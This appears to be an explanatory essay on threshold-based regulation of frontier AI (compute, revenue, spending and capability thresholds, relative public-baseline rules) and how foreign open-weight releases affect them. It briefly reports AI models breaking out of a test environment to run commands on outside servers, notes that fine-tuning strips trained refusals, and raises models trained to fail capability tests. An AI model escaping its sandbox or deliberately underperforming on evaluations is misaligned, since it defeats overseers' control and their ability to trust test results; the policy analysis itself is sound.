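# Threshold-based regulation of frontier AI models and open-weight releases abroad

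## Frontier models, open weights and the need for a regulatory line

Threshold-based regulation of frontier AI places duties, such as safety tests, outside audits and incident reports, only on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The threshold that separates them from other developers may be a stated quantity, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, or a comparison with other models. Either kind binds the developers whom the government can reach. Since early 2025, however, companies abroad, most of them Chinese, have published highly capable models as files that anyone can download. Experts disagree about whether domestic safety rules still serve their purpose once such files exist. The answer depends on how models work, how companies release them and where legislators set the threshold.

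### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise research and operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. Definitions of "frontier model" vary beyond this, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed one. It groups the proposed definitions into those that compare a model with its rivals, those based on danger (capabilities sufficient "to pose severe risks to public safety") and those that include size or computation.

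The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, define frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more exact, counting a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of standard tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks whether a model outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

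All of these lines move over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for size or computation, on the grounds that the boundary shifts with the technology and with the tools and permissions people give a model. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer at the frontier because others have overtaken it, but it can still do whatever harm it could do then. Much of the argument over thresholds arises because "frontier" describes a model's rank, while danger depends on its absolute capability.

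### Weights, and who holds them

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over an enormous number of examples, until the outputs are good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer ends up with a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

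The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the model runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore see what each account requests, cut off a customer, quickly add a filter for every user, or withdraw the model.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented machines, and modify it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer then loses the ability to gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the practice.

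Some of the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help are in its weights, chiefly the refusals it learns in training. Others, such as filters and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers and are not included when the weights are published. The French company Mistral claimed an average refusal rate of 96.6% on harmful requests when it released its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to the technology site iXBT in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). iXBT reported that Mistral also warned that the protections on its own API do not cover copies hosted by others, and that those who run the model must build their own protections.

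A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe the cost and effort as minimal in *Beyond the Binary*. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, a later essay from their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, counts thousands of variants without safeguards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Tse and colleagues are more cautious about how easily this can be done with the largest models, which require substantial hardware and skill to run and retrain, and they expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of those models. That seems right for whoever does the retraining, but it is less reassuring about everyone else because, as they also point out, one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with many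 others.

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. Hosting sites can delete the files, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant obstacle for casual users, though a determined person will find a copy on another site or a private disk. When researchers find a flaw in a closed model, the developer can correct it for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Licence terms do little to prevent prohibited uses. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted them anyway. A government can order a withdrawal, but the order will not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

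People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, the term means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code. An equivalent AI release would include the weights, the training code and an account of the training data, but few companies release the last two. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition, though it also mentions a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together. The distinction matters less for regulating dangerous capabilities than the dispute over the term suggests, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only the weights. The lack of data is a problem for researchers trying to reproduce or audit the model.

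Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can study a model's internals, which an API does not expose. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their premises, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model when its developer never would. *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. The difficulty lies with the strongest models, and it matters where those are developed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models, all of them Chinese and some months behind the best American closed models.

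### The harms that frontier rules aim at

Help with cyberattacks is the harm with the most evidence. AI systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, from two closed models. It regards the open-weight release of highly cyber-capable models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

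The fear about biological weapons is that a model will give a novice the laboratory guidance that used to require an expert. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. It is uncertain how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold a novice back.

Loss of control occurs when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, concluded that existing systems were not capable of this. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's servers (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). The episode fell short of a lasting loss of control, but it weakens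 the report's conclusion.

Open weights affect the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control differently. They matter a great deal for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because they give people who would misuse a model a second source of the same help, without safeguards. Loss of control can occur before any release, open or closed, if an agent escapes from its developer's test environment. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

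### Why regulators draw a line

Most AI models pose none of these dangers to a serious degree, and the duties that would reduce them are expensive. Dangerous-capability tests take specialist staff, auditors need time and access, and somebody has to read the incident reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote for the state's governor, cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. According to the report, the benefits probably far exceed that sum, and incident reporting is among the cheaper duties because a company pays only when something has gone wrong. Even so, a university laboratory that had to meet all these duties for every model would stop building models.

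Regulators therefore use a threshold, which the California report defines as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Thresholds are common in other fields of law. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones, and businesses below $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. In AI, a threshold lets regulators concentrate on a handful of developers and, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues, avoid burdening small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. That article treats the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny without determining whether they are dangerous.

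Ideally, governments would set the threshold by how dangerous a model is. But they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives as the reason for using a proxy. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which a developer can estimate in advance. Any such threshold is crude because risk rises gradually, and two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of it.

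A fixed threshold is a value, such as 10^26 FLOP, that stays in place until someone changes it. A relative threshold is set by comparison with other models, so it moves as they improve. One proposal sets a relative threshold at the public baseline, the capability of the best model available to the public at a given date, and regulates only what exceeds it.

### A case with two countries

Suppose everyone agrees on a single scale of capability. Country A's leading developer has trained, but not yet released, a closed model that scores 120, while the best model available to the public anywhere scores 90. The new model carries duties whether A fixes its threshold at 100 or ties it to the public baseline, currently 90, because 120 exceeds both.

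Now a developer in country B, which imposes no such duties, publishes the weights of a model that also scores 120, and people in country A can download them.

Under the fixed threshold, A's developer must still test its model, submit to audits and report incidents. But a person whom the regulated model refuses to help can now download the foreign one, modify it so that it no longer refuses, and ask again. A's developer keeps paying for precautions that its competitor skips, and those precautions now prevent less misuse because the same capability is available without them.

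Under the relative threshold, the foreign company's release raises the public baseline from 90 to 120. A's model no longer exceeds the baseline, so its developer's duties lapse, even though no regulator in A has examined either model or concluded that a score of 120 is safe. The duties return only when somebody in A builds a model that scores above 120.

Defenders of the relative rule can reply that it should work this way because what matters is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If anyone can obtain a model that scores 120, another model with the same score adds little risk. This argument has some force for misuse but much less for loss of control, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in A does its damage whether or not B has published an equally capable model.

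The case also assumes that the foreign model is fully equal. If the release scored 110, A's developer would remain above both lines. In practice there has usually been some such gap, which AISI values because it gives defenders of computer systems time to prepare.

American policy came close to the two-country case in the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which, by Stout's account, even sceptical observers rated about level with the best public models of early that year. On 4 August the White House told American developers that its new voluntary testing programme would exclude Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes the programme as covering only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capability,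 a relative threshold that the companies and the White House may interpret differently. American open-weight models are also excluded, at least until one makes a leap in capability. For now, Washington wants to test the strongest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release, but is not asking to test Moonshot's.

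## Fixed thresholds: compute, revenue and tested capability

The US government's testing programme is unusual in sorting models by what they can do. The frontier AI laws that the European Union and several American states have passed start with training compute, and the state laws then sort developers by revenue. A company can find either figure in its own records, but neither measures danger directly, which causes most of the problems with fixed thresholds.

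### How to count training compute

The usual estimate of training compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of text it will learn from:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses at any one time) and D is the number of training tokens, the words or fragments of words into which developers split the text.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models consist of a large number of sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Such a model may contain a trillion parameters but use 50 billion at a time,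 so only the 50 billion count.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The model would reach that threshold at about 33 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 333 trillion.

Whether this model stays below the EU's threshold depends on what counts as training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for this. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, broad dataset. The EU AI Act counts all the compute a developer uses to improve the model before deployment, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). If the developer in the example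 used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on those stages, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The developer measures its own training compute, and a regulator who doubts the result can check it against the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator would have reason to question a company that ran such a cluster for three months and reported less. The check is harder for a foreign open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the files can work out the parameter count, N, but the regulator has to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens, D, and the chips are in another jurisdiction.

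### The compute lines now in law

Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

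A developer can rebut the presumption with evidence that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties remain. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results and number of users, and can change the EU's threshold through secondary legislation.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations began in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies that trained models above the threshold to notify the Department of Commerce and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold. California's SB 53 of 2025, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 all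 define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, shows that these state laws have much in common. When a developer above the threshold releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

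The European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is subject to systemic-risk duties in Europe and none under the American state laws. Neither threshold is a scientifically established point at which danger begins. More training compute lowers a model's error rate smoothly and predictably, but particular skills improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to test scoring that counts nearly right answers as wrong. This explanation hardly matters to a regulator, because a cyberattack either works or does not. A model slightly below the threshold may already have the skill that the legislators had in mind.

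### Why a compute line ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, through better data, training algorithms and network designs. This is called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln r months. At a factor of 3 a year, what once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 25 months. At a factor of 6, it takes about 15 months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found a slower pace for language models, with improved algorithms worth a doubling of compute every nine months, but a tenfold fall at that pace still takes only two and a half years.

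The American threshold is now more than three years old. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. At the slower pace, it would take about 5 × 10^24. Both figures are below even the EU's threshold. These rates are averages for general performance and may not hold for a particular dangerous skill, so the result is at best a rough guide. But the error would have to be very large for 10^26 to mark the same level of danger as it did in 2023.

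The compute used to train notable models, by contrast, grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to the same article. If that continues, more developers will cross any fixed threshold each year, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models that took a great deal of compute while missing efficient ones that are just as capable. Raising it would exempt more of the ordinary models but also miss more of the efficient ones.

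Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably answer that the first developer to reach a new capability usually uses far more compute than those who follow, so a threshold that catches only that developer still gives governments and companies a chance to study the capability and prepare defences before cheap versions spread. This is a good argument for having a compute threshold, but it means accepting that the threshold will miss most of the models that follow, including many open-weight models.

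Training-compute thresholds also miss the compute a model uses after training. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 10^11 FLOP per token for the model with 50 billion active parameters. If that model writes a million tokens of intermediate reasoning before answering a hard question, it uses 10^17 FLOP, roughly one ninety-millionth of its training compute. Reasoning at length can markedly improve the answer without changing the training figure. A regulator could not easily add this compute to the count, because the total depends on how much each user chooses to use. Someone who has downloaded the weights can rent more machines and let the model reason for longer.

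Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, describes other ways around a compute threshold in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). A developer can arrange its training to stay under the threshold, and later steps that need little compute, such as fine-tuning, can change what a model does without pushing it over. She would therefore combine any compute threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and attention to how the developer releases the model, including whether it publishes the weights. This seems right, and it is close to what the EU already does by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold.

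### Revenue tests and the case for regulating developers

A compute threshold alone would put the same duties on Google and on a start-up that had spent all its funding on one large training run. State legislators therefore added a revenue test. In California, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and the New York and Illinois laws closely follow this definition. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its weights from theft and decides whether to use a model internally. Illinois also requires audits by independent third parties.

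Utah's HB 286 had the same compute and $500 million thresholds, but it died in the state senate after the White House told the majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Companies already calculate revenue, accountants check it, and it remains a meaningful measure when training algorithms improve. But it measures commercial success, so a laboratory that raises $2 billion from investors, trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and earns $40 million a year must report incidents in California but need not publish a framework.

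The weakness is even greater when the test applies to revenue from a single system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system must have cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. As written, the bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

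Open-weight developers are more likely to fall below a revenue threshold than closed developers with equally capable models, even though they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once they have published its weights. A company that sells access to a closed model earns money each time someone uses it, but a company that publishes its weights earns nothing when people run the model on their own machines. Whether a foreign developer exceeds the threshold also depends heavily on its other businesses. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, would exceed $500 million on its online shops alone, whereas a start-up with a similar model might not. A foreign company that trains its models efficiently enough to stay below 10^26 FLOP is outside these laws altogether, however much it earns.

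In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose making the developer the main object of regulation. A company's duties would depend on the overall scale of its AI work, and they suggest annual research and development spending of $1 billion as a possible test. They argue partly that the compute behind a model has become a poor guide to what it can do, because developers now gain so much from later training and longer reasoning. A company can also keep one training run below a compute threshold much more easily than it can hide $1 billion of spending.

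They also argue that many of the risks come from how a company behaves, which rules about individual models address poorly. A company may have weak security, or give an unreleased model too much freedom on the company's computers, and these failings affect every model it builds. Governments already supervise large banks as institutions, not just their individual loans.

The argument is persuasive for loss of control and for theft of weights, neither of which depends on a release. It is weaker for misuse, because an attacker can use any model that is good enough, whatever the size of the company that trained it. A spending test catches some developers that a revenue test misses, including a well-funded laboratory that gives its models away, but not a small developer that copies leading models cheaply, for instance by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

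### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses compute, revenue and spending together. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. The bill starts from the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run. It then sorts developers into three tiers.

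| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Also publish and follow a risk framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit, register with the Department of Commerce and regularly report risks from internal use |
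| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether its precautions are adequate |

The compliance auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, which could be easy if the framework is lax. The verifier must judge whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. Only the largest companies would face this assessment, which would cover models they use internally as well as those they release.

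The revenue threshold for the middle tier is so low that coverage depends mostly on spending. A company that earns $300 million a year and spends $700 million on AI development would escape California's duties for large developers, but would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin as saying that tying coverage to research spending keeps the bill to a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups. The spending threshold would also keep a foreign open-weight developer that spent $250 million a year out of the middle tier. If its model exceeded 10^26 operations, that developer would still owe the lowest tier's reports, though American authorities might not be able to make it file them.

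The U.S. House of Representatives bill, as drafted, provides poorly for updating its thresholds. An official at the Department of Commerce would review them at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", yet advances in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because developers can then train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. Lowering it would require a new act of Congress.

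With a fixed threshold, applying the bill still requires some comparison with what is already public. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers "not publicly available" help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. It separately excludes information available in similar form elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not claim the exclusion because a foreign open-weight model gives the same answer. The developer might still argue that anything a downloadable model provides is publicly available, so its own model's help falls outside the definition. It would help if the drafters clarified this, because the duty to assess catastrophic risk depends on it.

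The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

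None of this was law at the start of December 2026. LegiScan's legislative tracking entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there in September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

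The dispute is partly about state powers. The July text would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text had not followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith observed in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that states were still legislating in early December without a comprehensive federal law. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. For now, the state laws are the only American statutes with a 10^26 threshold.

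### Testing for dangerous capability

The federal government's current programme tests what a model can do, at least in cyberattacks, instead of using compute, revenue or spending as a proxy. It is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June.

The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide how well a model must do to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency designates these models after consulting other officials. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get it early to strengthen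 their defences.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order expressly bars the use of its frontier-model provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Officials were to do so in a framework due by August, which the White House has since decided to keep secret.

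There are good reasons to keep some of the test secret. A useful test of cyber capability has to resemble real attacks, so if the NSA writes it, the questions may reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about and what it considers difficult. If the test were published, developers could also train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score would then overstate its ability. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could instead train its model to fail.

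These reasons apply to the test questions and methods. They are less convincing as reasons to hide which kinds of capability put a model over the threshold. De Mooy cites the precedent of American export controls, which for decades have publicly specified which products need scrutiny, for instance by the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She wants officials to do the same for AI, so that a developer could predict before a training run ends whether its model would face review. She also wants a firm time limit, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal, none of which would require the NSA to disclose its test questions.

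Concentrated authority is a separate problem, because the director of the NSA has a leading part in setting the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. An extra assessor would use up part of a 30-day window, but a second opinion seems worth the time. The paper also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. By De Mooy's count, about 100 organisations had early access by August, and the government had not published how it chose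 them.

Events over the summer made the programme seem less voluntary. The government used an export control order to shut down access to Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy suspects that companies comply because resisting would be worse for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and in mid-October he was still asking which models it covers. A company that doesn't know the threshold, but knows what happened to Anthropic, has good reason to submit every strong model it builds. That may well make the programme more effective, but it gives officials a great deal of power without the limits that a statute would normally set.

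Tested capability still has an advantage over compute and revenue for foreign releases. The NSA needs a developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, but it can download an open-weight model and run the same tests on its own machines, regardless of who published the model or how little it cost to train. A fixed pass mark would also continue to indicate the same level of capability as training became cheaper, although better software around a model and longer reasoning could still raise the model's score after the test. But if a downloaded foreign model passes the mark, officials can warn hospitals, banks and utilities only after those organisations have lost the 30 days they were supposed to have to prepare.

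## Regulating only models that exceed the best publicly available one

A fixed capability test would give a closed American model and a downloadable Chinese one the same verdict, but only the American developer could be sure of having to act on it. A relative threshold at the public baseline could spare that developer. Let C be a model's capability on an agreed scale, B(t) the public baseline at time t, and m a margin. The model carries duties at time t if

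C > B(t) + m

In the two-country case m was zero, so the duties on A's model, at 120, ended when the foreign release raised B(t) from 90 to 120. The formula is short because all the hard decisions are made in defining its terms.

### Settling the terms

"Available to the public" could mean that anyone can download a model or that anyone can buy access to it, and the choice affects which models the rule covers. If paid access counts, a closed model becomes part of the baseline when its developer opens it to customers. It can then no longer exceed the baseline, so the developer's duties for that model end at launch, and the rule covers only models that developers are still testing, using internally or showing to selected partners. One company's launch would also exempt its rivals' equally capable models.

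Using closed models as the baseline makes little sense if the aim is to prevent misuse. Their safeguards keep much of their capability from attackers, so downloadable models are a better measure of what a malicious person can already obtain.

A single overall score can also mislead. Suppose A's closed model scores 120 overall and 110 on a test of cyberattacks, while the foreign release scores 120 overall but only 80 on the cyber test. Under the overall score, A's developer is free of its duties, although no public model matches its model's skill at cyberattacks. The alternative is to set a baseline for each danger and apply duties to any model that exceeds at least one. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended a similar approach to monitoring in its 2024 report on open weights, in which the government would list specific risks and keep indicators and thresholds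 for each. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives skill at finding software vulnerabilities as an example of a property that a threshold could use.

Separate baselines take more work, because somebody has to test every strong open-weight model for every danger. In biology, the best public tool may not be a general-purpose model. The NTIA pointed out that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than the "tens of billions" in President Biden's definition of dual-use foundation models.

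The margin m allows for measurement error, since two models one point apart may be equally capable. It also reflects the regulator's caution. A positive margin exempts models slightly better than the public one, and a negative margin covers some that are no better. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar choice for compute thresholds. A threshold above the frontier catches only models with novel, unpredictable capabilities, even though models at the frontier may already be dangerous. Setting the threshold below the frontier is the most cautious option but may burden developers needlessly.

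Someone must then certify B(t). Every developer of a closed model would like it to be high, and companies' published scores are a poor guide because companies choose different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different set of benchmarks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. An agency would have to download the leading open-weight models and test them under the same conditions as the closed ones.

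The White House's testing programme already has this problem. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that two of the programme's criteria, "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk", lack clear definitions.

The last choice is whether duties lapse when B(t) rises. If they lapse at once, a foreign company can end an American audit halfway through by releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable model. A regulator could reduce this risk by updating the threshold only at set intervals. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a compute threshold that the regulator resets at the start of each three-month period, based on the largest model then in existence.

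Another option is to keep the duties until somebody shows that they no longer serve a purpose. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest an exemption for a model that has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of deployment. Legislators could make this exemption automatic or require evidence and a regulator's approval. Requiring approval is much safer, because someone then has to look at the model before the duties end.

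### The argument from marginal risk

The case for a relative threshold starts from marginal risk, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made central to the debate about open models in 2024. The NTIA adopted the same standard that year, advising the government to consider restricting model weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It found too little evidence either to restrict them at the time or to rule out doing so later.

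The same reasoning applies to closed models. If anyone can download a model that scores 90, a start-up's closed model that scores 85 gives an attacker very little extra help. Auditing the start-up's model would cost as much as auditing a dangerous one and would prevent hardly any harm. A threshold set at the level of the best public model exempts the start-up without requiring anyone to estimate its revenue or count its chips.

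The NTIA recommended audits especially for closed models that exceed advanced open-weight ones, because they indicate what open-weight models will be able to do later. It called the time before open-weight models catch up a "policymaking runway", and restrictions on open models work best during that time. An audit of a model well below the baseline gives no such warning. This is probably the best argument for the rule, since it holds even if the older models are dangerous.

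Supporters can also claim that this threshold won't become outdated, because it moves with the best publicly available model and needs no new legislation. Arnold and Bernardo expect legislators to leave out any mechanism for updating thresholds unless it has determined supporters. They cite SB 1047, an earlier California bill whose final draft provided for no updates except an inflation adjustment.

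Under a relative rule, legislators don't have to revise a fixed number, but the regulator still has to revise the tests used to measure the baseline. When the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer separate them, and somebody has to write a harder one. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a metric that works today may not work as well a year from now, and therefore argues that any legal definition of frontier AI should be changeable.

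### The American export rule of January 2025

Nobody seems to have published this exact rule as the basis for a whole system of safety duties. The NTIA came close by giving priority to auditing models above the open-weight baseline, but it did not propose exempting all the others. The closest match in law was an export control from the last days of the Biden administration.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The bureau expected the risks to be most acute at the "constantly advancing frontier". It hoped that controls there would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights spread worldwide.

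The basic threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, which the bureau considered a reasonable proxy for performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule did not control open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, which, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, allowed the threshold to "float upwards" as developers published larger models. If P is the training compute of that published model, a closed model needed a licence only if

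training compute > the larger of 10^26 and P

If a company published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it used three times the original threshold.

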